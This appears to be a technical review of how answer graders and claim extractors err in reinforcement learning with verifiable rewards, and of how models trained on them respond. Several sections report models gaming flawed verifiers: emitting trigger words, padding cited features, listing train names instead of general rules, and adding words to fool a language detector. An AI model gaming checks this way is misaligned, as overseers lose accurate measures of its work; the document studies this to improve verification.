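*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined correct answers that a rule-based grader had rejected. The researchers had a smaller reasoning model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, graded them with a tool called Prime Verifier, and kept the roughly 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed. Two language models then reviewed each rejection, and the researchers counted it as false only if both judged the answer correct. By this measure, about 87,000 of the rejections (38.5%) were false.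 The researchers found one mistake in a random sample of 200 of these. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of model-generated responses. A verifier that rejected only three answers, one of them correct, would have a figure of 33% even if it had graded thousands of others properly. The share of correct answers that Prime Verifier rejected must be lower. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million, so if few responses lacked a boxed answer, the verifier accepted roughly 775,000. If nearly all of those were correct, the 87,000 false rejections amount to about 10% of correct answers. This rough estimate is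 in line with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured in mathematics.

Xu and colleagues kept only responses with a boxed answer, so their figure measures normalisation and comparison and excludes answers that the verifier missed because they weren't boxed. Of the results above, only Verma's and the first gain in *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* measure the search for the answer separately, and neither compares the extracted answers with those a careful reader would find.

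### Why these are not rates of missed violations

When rule-based answer graders make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers, as expected from the form of their check. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones.

Looser matching can reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared two graders on open-ended questions. Exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A grader that only required one answer to contain the other rejected 19 of the correct answers and accepted 2 of the wrong ones.

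These results don't establish the rate at which a verifier misses violations. That rate is a share of bad outputs, and most of these studies measured shares of good outputs or of rejections. A sample of 26 wrong answers is also so small that, even with no false acceptances, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%.

High precision also does not show that a verifier rejects most wrong answers, because precision depends on how many wrong answers it had to grade. A verifier with a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.99 that grades 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct, accepts 704 correct answers and about 7 wrong ones, which is 3.6% of the 200 wrong answers. If 950 are correct, the same precision and recall imply that it accepts about 8 of the 50 wrong answers, or about 17%.

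The larger obstacle is that the citation rule has a different form, so a lost claim can make it accept bad work, whereas a lost answer makes a grader reject good work. The grading studies show that widely used extraction steps lose or garble content, and that the loss depends heavily on format. They don't show how much a different step would lose when extracting something else.

A final answer is also unusually easy to find. A response normally has only one, often near the end, and the prompt can ask the model to put it in a box. A prompt could also ask the model to mark every factual claim, but the verifier would then depend on the model to mark the claims that lack a citation.

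## What is lost when text is broken into claims before it is checked?

A biography or a research report may contain dozens of factual claims and no single final answer. To check such a text, developers often have a language model rewrite it as a list of short claims, which is the extraction step. A second program then compares each claim with search results, a source document or a rule.

FActScore, an early method of this kind, splits biographies into single facts and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. Other pipelines check claims with fixed rules. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), a language model extracts claims from prognosis reports, and a program flags any claim that relies on a kind of data the patient's record lacks.

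### Where claims drop out

Most extraction steps leave out opinions, advice and speculation on purpose, since nobody can look these up. Deciding which content is unverifiable is difficult. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, which processes an answer sentence by sentence and first removes content it classifies as unverifiable. It dropped a sentence about the many archaeological discoveries that had changed our understanding of history, because the sentence named none of them. From another sentence, it kept the claim that logging and mining threaten certain organisms but dropped the claim that these organisms may not survive much longer without conservation.

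Claimify drops any sentence whose meaning it can't settle from the context, even if part of it is clear. One answer described nuclear power as carbon-free and able to run in any weather, under a label about small modular reactors. Claimify couldn't tell whether the sentence was about those reactors or nuclear power in general, so it extracted nothing, although a fact-checker could have looked up either version. This caution makes sense for a tool that reports verdicts on individual claims, because it avoids checking a claim the writer never made, but it is riskier in a verifier that has to pass or fail the whole answer.

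Decomposition can also leave separate claims merged. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a statement with several parts was left as one unit, the verifier tended to accept it on evidence for only some of them. Under a citation rule, a merged claim could likewise pass with a citation that supports only half of it.

Some pipelines limit the number of claims they extract. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) includes the extraction prompt and settings for one such system, HallDetect. The prompt limits the extractor to four claims per sentence or ten in total, whichever is lower. If a response of three or more sentences makes 20 claims, at least half therefore go unchecked. The extractor's output also stops at 512 tokens. These limits probably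 mattered little in the paper's own tests, which mostly used short summaries, but they would matter a great deal for a long report.

HallDetect still caught between 96% and 100% of the unfaithful news summaries in its main test, partly because it flagged responses readily. Between 36% and 42% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. A detection rate for whole responses is therefore a poor measure of extraction recall, since a verifier can miss the false claim in a response and flag the response for another reason.

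An extracted claim can lack context needed to check it correctly. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which a guest supported government regulations. If the extracted claim says only that he supports government regulations, a search may turn up his opposition to regulating something else, and the verifier will reject a true statement. They tested four extraction methods by adding the missing context to each claim and searching again. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, though some of these changes may reflect only different search results.

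Finally, the extraction step may fail on a whole document. The dementia study leaves such reports out of its claim-level scores but publishes the failure rate, so readers can tell what share of the reports the scores cover.

### How much extractors miss

Metropolitansky and Larson also measured how much of the verifiable content each method captured. They ran every method with GPT-4o on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. GPT-4o also split each sentence into pieces of information, labelled each piece as verifiable or not, and judged whether the extracted claims covered it. In the table, precision is the share of covered pieces that were verifiable.

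| Method | Sentences with a claim from which it extracted anything | Verifiable pieces covered | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 99.6% | 92.2% | 81.2% |
| Claimify | 93.9% | 87.6% | 96.7% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 56.1% | 98.6% |

VeriScore, which other researchers use to evaluate and train models, missed almost half of the verifiable content, though nearly all of the few claims it extracted were appropriate. DnD and SAFE extracted claims from nearly every sentence, including more than 93% of those that contained none. Under a citation rule, VeriScore's omissions would cause false acceptances, and the surplus claims from DnD and SAFE would cause false rejections.

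These figures depend on what counts as verifiable, and Claimify's designers set that standard themselves. They reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of GPT-4o's coverage labels. However, they left out the 19% of sentences on which GPT-4o and the human annotators disagreed about whether there was any claim. Those sentences were probably harder, so recall on all the text may be lower.

A study with human reference claims found even larger gaps. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) had three annotators mark the forward-looking claims in each of 50 filings by companies about to sell shares to the public. The study kept the 5,066 claims that at least two annotators had marked and asked ten language models to find them. Recall ranged from 17.7% for a small Nemotron model to 82.9% for Gemma 4 31B. For every model, fewer than one in five extracted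 passages matched a marked claim, so the models with high recall also returned a lot of surplus text.

Recall also varied by subject. GPT-6 Luna found 80.4% of claims about market opportunity but only 45.2% of those about governance, staff and culture, the category with the lowest recall for nine of the ten models. The gap between subjects was smaller when the researchers supplied the claims and asked the models only to categorize them. This is good evidence that the models missed content, because they handled the claims better when they didn't have to find them. Most of the ten models were small or open-weight, and stronger ones may miss less.

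Other studies report few omissions. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors reviewed 410 claims extracted from 15 responses and found three missing, a recall of about 99.3%. *VetScore* (2026), on veterinary question answering, reports no omissions in 120 text segments, although the extractor did not fully split three of them. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, estimates that its pipeline verifies about 91% of verifiable claims.

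Part of the difference is that splitting up a paragraph of plain facts is easier than finding scattered promises in a long legal document. The review method probably matters too, because someone who looks for gaps in the extractor's list may overlook a claim that an annotator reading only the text would have marked. Even trained annotators disagree about what a claim is. In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, agreement on whether a sentence contained a claim began at 0.44 and reached 0.72 after two practice rounds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

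The extractor may also produce different claims from the same text. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. They had two people review 300 extracted claims, and VeriScore matched the reviewers' consensus on 84%. This review tested the checking step but could not reveal omissions, because every claim in the sample had already been extracted.

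*EAVer* (2026) compares extracted claims with a reference list, and its extraction score falls when a claim is missing. It also reports a false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that the system labels as supported. A claim that the system never extracts gets no label, so omissions cannot raise this rate. A developer who looked only at this rate could conclude that the system verifies claims carefully when its extractor is missing the false ones.

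### CAPE: training on outputs that pass

Ball's CAPE puts extraction inside a training loop. A language model converts each output into a structured record called a PredicateGraph, which lists the output's claims, citations, calculations, tool calls and code blocks. Rules then run on the record. One is the citation rule, another requires the number sent to a calculator to match the number the model had worked out, and another bans certain dangerous functions in code. The rule language is limited so that every rule finishes running and gives the same verdict on the same record.

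If the rules find no violation, CAPE adds the output to the training set unchanged. If they find one, CAPE tries to correct it by substituting the right value, inserting a missing element or having a language model rewrite the passage. It then repeats the extraction and checks on the corrected version and adds that version to the training set if it passes. Finally, CAPE fine-tunes the model to imitate the outputs in the set, and the cycle starts again.

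An output with a missed violation is therefore treated as a good example. The research assistant's answer from the opening example would pass, and the model would learn to imitate it, including its uncited claim. The same can happen after a correction, because the corrected version goes through the same extraction step.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, and 100 of them contain one uncited claim each. Five of those claims are in a format the extractor cannot read, and it misses 3.2% of the other 95, or about three. If every correction succeeds, the number of answers with an uncited claim in the training set falls from 100 to about eight. But the unreadable format now accounts for five of the eight remaining uncited claims, compared with five of the original 100.

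Ball concludes that CAPE involves "no reward hacking from proxy optimization" because the training signal directly reflects whether an output meets the specification. The example partly supports this. The blind format is no more common in the training set than it was before, and fine-tuning imitates every accepted answer, whereas RLVR favours those that beat their group's average. But the signal is indirect because it depends on what the extractor found. Ball acknowledges this when warning about blind spots, and also warns of models that satisfy the letter of a rule while violating its spirit. CAPE also slightly favours the blind format, because it discards outputs whose correction fails but keeps those whose violations it missed.

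The table shows the reported violation rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a standard method that trains a model on comparisons between pairs of responses.

| Training | Arithmetic | Code safety | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.4% | 38.2% | 35.7% |
| DPO | 10.2% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| CAPE, extraction by Llama-4-70B | 4.1% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
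| CAPE, extraction by Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

CAPE with the stronger extractor had an average violation rate of 2.5%, 81% lower than DPO's 13.1%. Ball does not state what tool counted the violations. If it was the same kind of extractor, the rates leave out every violation it misses, and the true rate could be higher by an unknown amount. In separate experiments on properties such as whether an argument is sound, the reported scores came from the same kind of trained verifiers that CAPE uses in training. The rule-based experiments may well have reused their training tools for scoring too.

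Ball had a model write eight candidates for each prompt and kept the first that passed every rule, and the violation rate was 4.5%. If the scoring repeated the filter exactly, violations would come only from prompts for which all eight candidates failed. That would happen about twice in 10,000 prompts if the candidates failed independently at the original model's average rate of 35%. The observed rate could be higher because all eight candidates may fail together on hard prompts, or because the scorer differed from the filter.

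Ball also reports a correlation of 0.94 between extraction error and the violation rate, and estimates that each percentage point of extraction error adds about 0.8 points of violations. The abstract gives the same figure for a different relationship, between verification accuracy and model size. One would expect a strong correlation if a poor extractor produced poor training data and an independent scorer counted the resulting violations. It could also arise if the same extractor did the scoring and its errors mostly made good outputs look like violations. The paper does not list the data points behind the correlation, so the correlation does not show how the outputs were scored.

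The 3.2% error rate also doesn't distinguish claims that the extractor missed from those it misread. Combining several extractors reduced the error to 1.4%. If three equally accurate extractors made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time. The smaller improvement suggests that the extractors share many of their errors, unless the additional ones were much less accurate. Repeated runs of one extractor agreed 99.6% of the time, but this doesn't show that it captures every claim, since an extractor whose format leaves out certain claims would miss them in every run.

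CAPE includes a step called meta-verification, which is supposed to check that the record faithfully represents the output. The published algorithm covers only the trained verifiers, and the reported benefit is a drop in invented problems from 19% to 4%. This drop is a reduction in false alarms and doesn't show how many missed claims the step would find.

Ball works at Superficial Labs, which promotes the method and runs CapabilityBench, a public registry for scoring models against such rules. The company released the rules and the format of the record, but not the full training data or the trained models, so outsiders cannot rescore the original outputs with a different extractor. The paper confirms no case of a missed violation entering the training set. That this could happen is inferred from how the algorithm works and from the extractor's nonzero error rate.

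### Fewer or vaguer claims

Training on claim-level scores could also change how many claims a model makes. If the reward is the share of extracted claims that evidence supports, a response with one supported claim scores 1, while a response with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.9. A model can therefore raise its reward by making fewer, safer claims, even if extraction is perfect.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that includes a term for detail, meant to prevent overly short responses. One such reward, from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), divides the number of supported claims by one more than the total. A response with a single true claim scores only 0.5, and one with nine true claims out of ten scores about 0.82. The formula discourages short answers, but like the Ragas score, it still rises when the extractor misses a false claim. If the extractor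 misses the one false claim in the second response, the reward rises to 0.9.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* that rewards based on FActScore teach models that "less is better". The table shows their results from training two 14-billion-parameter models with such a reward. Recall here is the number of supported facts in a response divided by a target number, capped at 1, so it measures how much the model said without comparing the response to a reference list of claims.

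| Starting model | Benchmark | Precision before and after | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | LongWiki | 0.435 → 0.473 | 0.661 → 0.532 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LongFact | 0.685 → 0.690 | 0.614 → 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Factory | 0.302 → 0.318 | 0.239 → 0.253 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LongWiki | 0.532 → 0.647 | 0.503 → 0.472 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LongFact | 0.760 → 0.780 | 0.403 → 0.406 |
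| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Factory | 0.286 → 0.351 | 0.138 → 0.143 |

Precision rose on all three benchmarks, but recall fell only on LongWiki and rose slightly on the other two. This only partly supports Li and colleagues' statement that such rewards consistently sacrifice recall for precision. The trade-off was larger when they rewarded only the average estimated truthfulness of the extracted claims, with Qwen's recall on LongWiki falling from 0.661 to 0.369 while its precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724.

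They also tested a version of the truthfulness reward that scores only claims outside a prepared checklist and gives full marks if there are none. An empty list of claims would therefore pass vacuously, but it would score zero on another term in their complete reward, which measures coverage of the checklist.

Amatya and colleagues report the most extreme loss of claims. They retrained one Llama model with five published methods for improving factuality. After training with one of them, FAITH, the model's biographies contained an average of 0.6 extracted claims, down from 27.6, yet FAITH had the highest precision of the five on biographies. On a set of general instructions, its precision was 0.101 when responses without claims scored zero and 0.781 when they were excluded. The researchers attribute the model's one-word answers to training on short reference answers and to a reward that accepts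 any answer contained in the reference. That reward doesn't use a claim extractor, so extraction did not cause the drop in claims.

The evidence on vagueness is closer to reward hacking than to missed extraction. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, when the reward covered factual precision alone, a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's in 43.5% of comparisons. Under another reward the figure was 36.9%, and the researchers found that the model had inflated its scores with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the figure to 54.4%, and precision still improved by 23.1 points. The extractor had found the general statements and the check had correctly accepted them, so the problem was that the check ignored relevance.

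Amatya and colleagues confirmed that this type of reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, so a model could exploit it. Their shorter training run, however, does not show that training made the model do so. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of its biographies, at the low end of the range for the methods that produced long answers.

None of these studies isolates extraction as the cause of fewer or vaguer claims. Li and colleagues and Amatya and colleagues counted only the claims an extractor returned. If the count falls after training, the model may be making fewer claims, or making as many in a form the extractor misses more often.

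## Do models learn to exploit what a grader misses?

When a verifier supplies training rewards, a false acceptance changes the model as well as its score. Whether a violation that the verifier occasionally misses becomes more frequent depends on how the training algorithm uses the verifier's decisions to update the model.

### From verdict to update

Most RLVR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. From the rewards for a group of responses to the same prompt, the algorithm computes an advantage for each response:

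advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem. The verifier accepts two correct answers and one wrong answer, and rejects the other five, which are all wrong. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, or about +1.29, and each rejected one gets about −0.77. Training therefore reinforces the accepted wrong answer as strongly as each of the two correct ones.

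A perfect verifier would have given the correct answers an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The single false acceptance trains the model toward one wrong answer instead of away from it, and weakens the push toward the correct answers by about a quarter. If the wrong answer had been the only one accepted, its advantage would have been +2.65, and it would have been the only answer reinforced. If the verifier had accepted all eight answers, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing.

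The algorithm applies the advantage to the whole response, so if an answer passes because the extraction step skipped an uncited claim, training also reinforces the format of that claim.

### Why one number describes only random errors

Theories of verifier error often combine the two error rates into one number:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

J is the probability that a correct answer passes minus the probability that a wrong one does. If a verifier rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, J is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Subtracting the group's mean removes the reward that right and wrong answers get equally, so the training signal in this example has 70% of its usual strength. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale again. The theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative.

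Experiments with random errors partly support this. In one described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4. The type of error also matters. In a code-generation experiment, the final score was 20.8 without errors. With J at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

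J is reliable only if every wrong answer is equally likely to pass, which is untrue when errors are systematic. Suppose a verifier never rejects a correct answer, and accepts a wrong one only if it is in a format that the extraction step cannot read. If 2% of wrong answers are in that format, J is 0.98 and the verifier looks almost perfect. But among answers in that format, right and wrong ones all pass, so J is zero. Training can also move answers into that format. If every wrong answer were in it, J would be zero overall, even though the verifier had not changed.

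### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors by deliberately adding them to the verdicts used as rewards in training. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can calculate the right answers, the researchers could track the models' true accuracy while rewarding them with the corrupted verdicts. Each run had 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 problems per step.

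The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved in a single attempt.

| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No error | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
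| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

In the first pattern, which the researchers call delay, random errors and systematic false rejections slowed training but usually had little effect on final accuracy. OLMo3 was a partial exception, finishing 13.5 points lower when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Accepting near misses or "Certainly" made accuracy plateau well below normal, and accepting "python" led to collapse.

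The advantage formula explains the plateau. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every near miss the models wrote, so nearly all responses in a group had the same reward, which made their advantages close to zero. The models therefore stopped learning before they could do the sums exactly.

The two keywords had such different effects because each led the models to write in a different style. Under "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Under "python", they wrote something that looked like computer code, followed it with an invented output, and gave that number as the answer. The verifier reinforced this method even though it almost never produced the right answer.

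A trigger is the property of a response that sets off the verifier's error. Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that responses containing it would have had under a perfect verifier. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group.

They then used three-word phrases from OLMo3's own writing as triggers, with a separate training run for each. Every phrase appeared in between 5% and 15% of the model's responses before training. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

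| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeat the prompt without answering |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Use the phrase in mostly correct working |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | Use the phrase in mostly correct working |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Answer correctly without the phrase |

Triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were frequent and faded if they were rare. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau even when they were rare, because the model picked them up as it learned to answer correctly. A rare trigger can fade partly because few groups contain it. If responses are independent, a phrase that appears in 5.9% of responses is absent from 78% of groups of four, compared with 58% for a phrase that appears in 12.8%.

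A low initial error rate in the verifier did little to protect the models. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo3. What a model tended to write mattered more than the initial error rate. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the error that had ruined the other models did not harm it.

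The trigger also had to work reliably. When "python" produced a false acceptance only 80% of the time, accuracy fell but did not fully collapse, and when it worked half the time, the models did not exploit it. An extraction step that sometimes misses a format may therefore be much safer than one that always does. The main results were similar with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3.

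In this experiment, the researchers introduced errors into the verdict by changing the reward after the extraction step had found the boxed answer. The study is therefore direct evidence about systematic false acceptance but not about missed content. However, a format that an extractor cannot read would resemble a keyword in one important way, because it would work on every prompt.

### Changing format to escape rejection

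Models also learned to avoid false rejections. When Egashira and colleagues rejected correct answers that used a common formula marker, the models stopped using the marker. In a more extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Almost all correct answers failed at first, but Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic in the usual way.

OLMo3 instead kept writing in English but added repetitive words, which caused the language-detection program to misidentify the language. That program was in effect an extraction step, because it read the raw text and passed a label to a rule. This is probably the clearest case in these experiments of a model learning to exploit a program's misreading, and the researchers had not planted the weakness. However, OLMo3 still had to get the sum right to earn a reward, so it was getting around an unreasonable rule rather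 than hiding a mistake.

Ordinary training produces a milder version of this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that if a string-matching parser rejects correct answers for cosmetic reasons, the model learns to write in the format the parser accepts. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much this change in format can inflate apparent progress.

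Lyu used multiple-choice questions on other subjects to compare released models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics with their base models. Extractors copied from public code mostly looked for a boxed answer first, while a second extractor also accepted an answer stated in the text. On four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain from training was 22.5 percentage points with the public extractors but 4.0 points with the second extractor on the same outputs, so 82% of the gain measured with the public extractors came from format. The figure was 77% when language models read the full responses instead.

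The cause was a change in where the models wrote their answers. Among responses in which Lyu's extractor found an answer, 26.6% from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% from the trained models. In mathematics, both sets of models boxed almost every answer. The habit of boxing answers had apparently spread from mathematics to subjects that the training never rewarded.

The public extractors missed answers that a careful reader would have found, so this is missed content in the strict sense. It is also evidence that released models had adapted, although the adaptation made their answers easier to extract. The effect varied a lot. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different method, almost none of the gain came from format, partly because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu chose the extractors for each benchmark, so the 82% does not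 describe the developers' published scores.

### Training with noisy extraction

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) corrupted the extraction step. Their task was to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Each policy was a list of rules about ten features, such as the tool the agent wanted to use and the user's role. The features had only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program could work out exactly which features had determined each decision.

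The extraction step listed the features that an explanation cited. The exact reward then combined precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (the share of necessary features that the explanation cited). The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps on this reward, and separately on seven kinds of degraded verifier. They also scored every response with the exact reward to see whether true quality rose or fell. Two figures in the table are from two runs with different random seeds.

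| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.731 |
| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Extraction noise of 5% | 0.821 |
| Extraction noise of 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Extraction noise of 30% | 0.641 |
| Language model as the extraction step | 0.865 |
| Policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Related features treated as one | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
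| Checks recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 |

Noise of 15% means that each of the ten features had a 15% chance of changing status, with a cited feature dropping off the list or an uncited one joining it. A rate of 5% puts at least one error in about 40% of lists, 15% in about 80%, and 30% in about 97%. At the two higher rates, the model ended up worse than it had been before training. The result also depended on a standard limit on the size of each update. In an earlier configuration without that limit, the model trained with 15% noise fell to 0.083.

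These runs show that unreliable extraction can spoil training even when nobody exploits it. They don't test whether a model would exploit a gap in extraction, because the noise was random. It affected every feature at the same rate, whatever the wording or format of the explanation, so the model could not have learned to hide features by writing differently.

The models did exploit the verifiers that overrated explanations. The sufficiency check tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features could never lower the reward, and the model learned to pad its explanations. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. On new policies, the first model scored 0.940 on the check, but its true score was 0.667. The recall-only check had the same weakness and led to the same padding. Here the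 extraction step listed the extra features correctly but the check did not penalize them, so the problem was a weak check rather than missed content.

Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. When the same amount of this misranking reached the model, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The damage from the sufficiency check shrank from 0.218 to between 0.017 and 0.096, for reasons the researchers could not identify. They did find that skill mattered, since a better-prepared version of another model, Phi-3.5-mini, showed clear damage from this check and a weaker version did not.

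One run used a judge model, Claude Haiku, in place of the program that extracted the cited features. The trained model's true score was 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. Haiku preferred the worse explanation in 9% of test pairs and, on average, slightly underrated explanations. This run is more informative than the noise runs in one respect, because a language model's mistakes are likely to depend on wording, which a model in training could learn to manipulate. But it was a single run with one judge model, and nobody knew whether Haiku made consistent errors that the trained model could exploit.

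### Two weak checks with different outcomes

In the experiments with planted flaws, the researchers chose what the verifier would get wrong. Two other studies used flaws that already existed, and in both, the extraction step worked but the check was weak.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One version earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per task, which miss many errors. The other earned them by passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained each version five times, for 400 steps each time.

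The version with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training. But it was only 0.20 points behind the other version on new tasks, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. False acceptances stayed about as common during training, making up 14.5% of accepted programs early on and 15.2% late. Most of the characteristic errors were already present in programs Zhang sampled from untrained models.

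The training signal favoured some bad programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger test suite, so only those programs got a positive advantage. Not all of them were wrong, because the larger suite also had faults. Zhang audited all 2,821 false acceptances from the Qwen runs and confirmed real errors in about 48% of them.

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests. False acceptances also did not increase in 800-step runs with two other models. For one of these models, though, the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

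Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found the opposite. They gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a general rule for which ones travel east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right label to each train in the example. A model could therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a general rule.

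The researchers detected this by changing the names of the trains and cars and testing the same answer again, since a real rule still works after the change but a list of names doesn't. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, one with the original checker and one with a stricter checker that changed the names. When the model was trained with the original checker, its scores on both checkers rose together until about step 250. Its score on the original checker then kept rising while its score on the stricter one levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. When the model was trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

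Some released models took the same shortcut. Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano used it 368 times and GPT-5 only four times. With GPT-5 mini, the number rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as the researchers increased its reasoning effort. Some answers were plain lists of the trains, and others were lists written as a rule. None of the models that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR used the shortcut, but they had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained. Some RLVR models, including Olmo-3 32B, never used it either. Olmo-3.1, which had more RLVR training, used it 13 times. The controlled experiment is therefore better evidence of cause than the comparison between released models.

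The outcomes probably differ in part because the trains shortcut works on every task, so a model that learns to list names can keep using it. A gap in MBPP's tests affects only one task, and a wrong program that passes because of it is useless on others. Even within the task that produced the most confirmed errors, the 55 wrong programs were all different. The two studies also used different models, tasks and training setups, so they do not prove this explanation. If it is right, a format that an extraction step cannot read is more like the trains shortcut, because it could hide a violation in response to any prompt.

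Gupta and Joshi place these results in a broader pattern in their survey. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that the model can trigger cause plateaus or collapse, including in training against judge models. Systematic errors that the model cannot trigger gradually reduce accuracy or have limited effects. Gupta and Joshi put the MBPP result in this last group. Their classification is hard to apply in advance, because the main evidence that the model could not exploit the MBPP errors is that it did not exploit them.

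### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied mathematically when reward and correctness diverge. They assumed that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so that its only errors are false acceptances. The share of all responses that are correct is then

correct responses = share accepted × (1 − share of accepted responses that are wrong)

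Suppose training raises the acceptance rate from 60% to 70%, while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The share of all responses that are both accepted and correct then falls from 54% to 49%, even though the average reward rises. This happens whenever the correct share of accepted responses falls by a larger factor than the acceptance rate rises.

Their equations contain a feedback loop. Accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so they affect the model more as they become more common. A second term can strengthen or counteract this effect, depending on whether the changes that make correct answers more likely also make accepted errors more likely. In a simple simulation, correctness improved throughout when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong,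 and fell from the beginning when 50% were wrong. Initial frequency also mattered in the arithmetic experiments.

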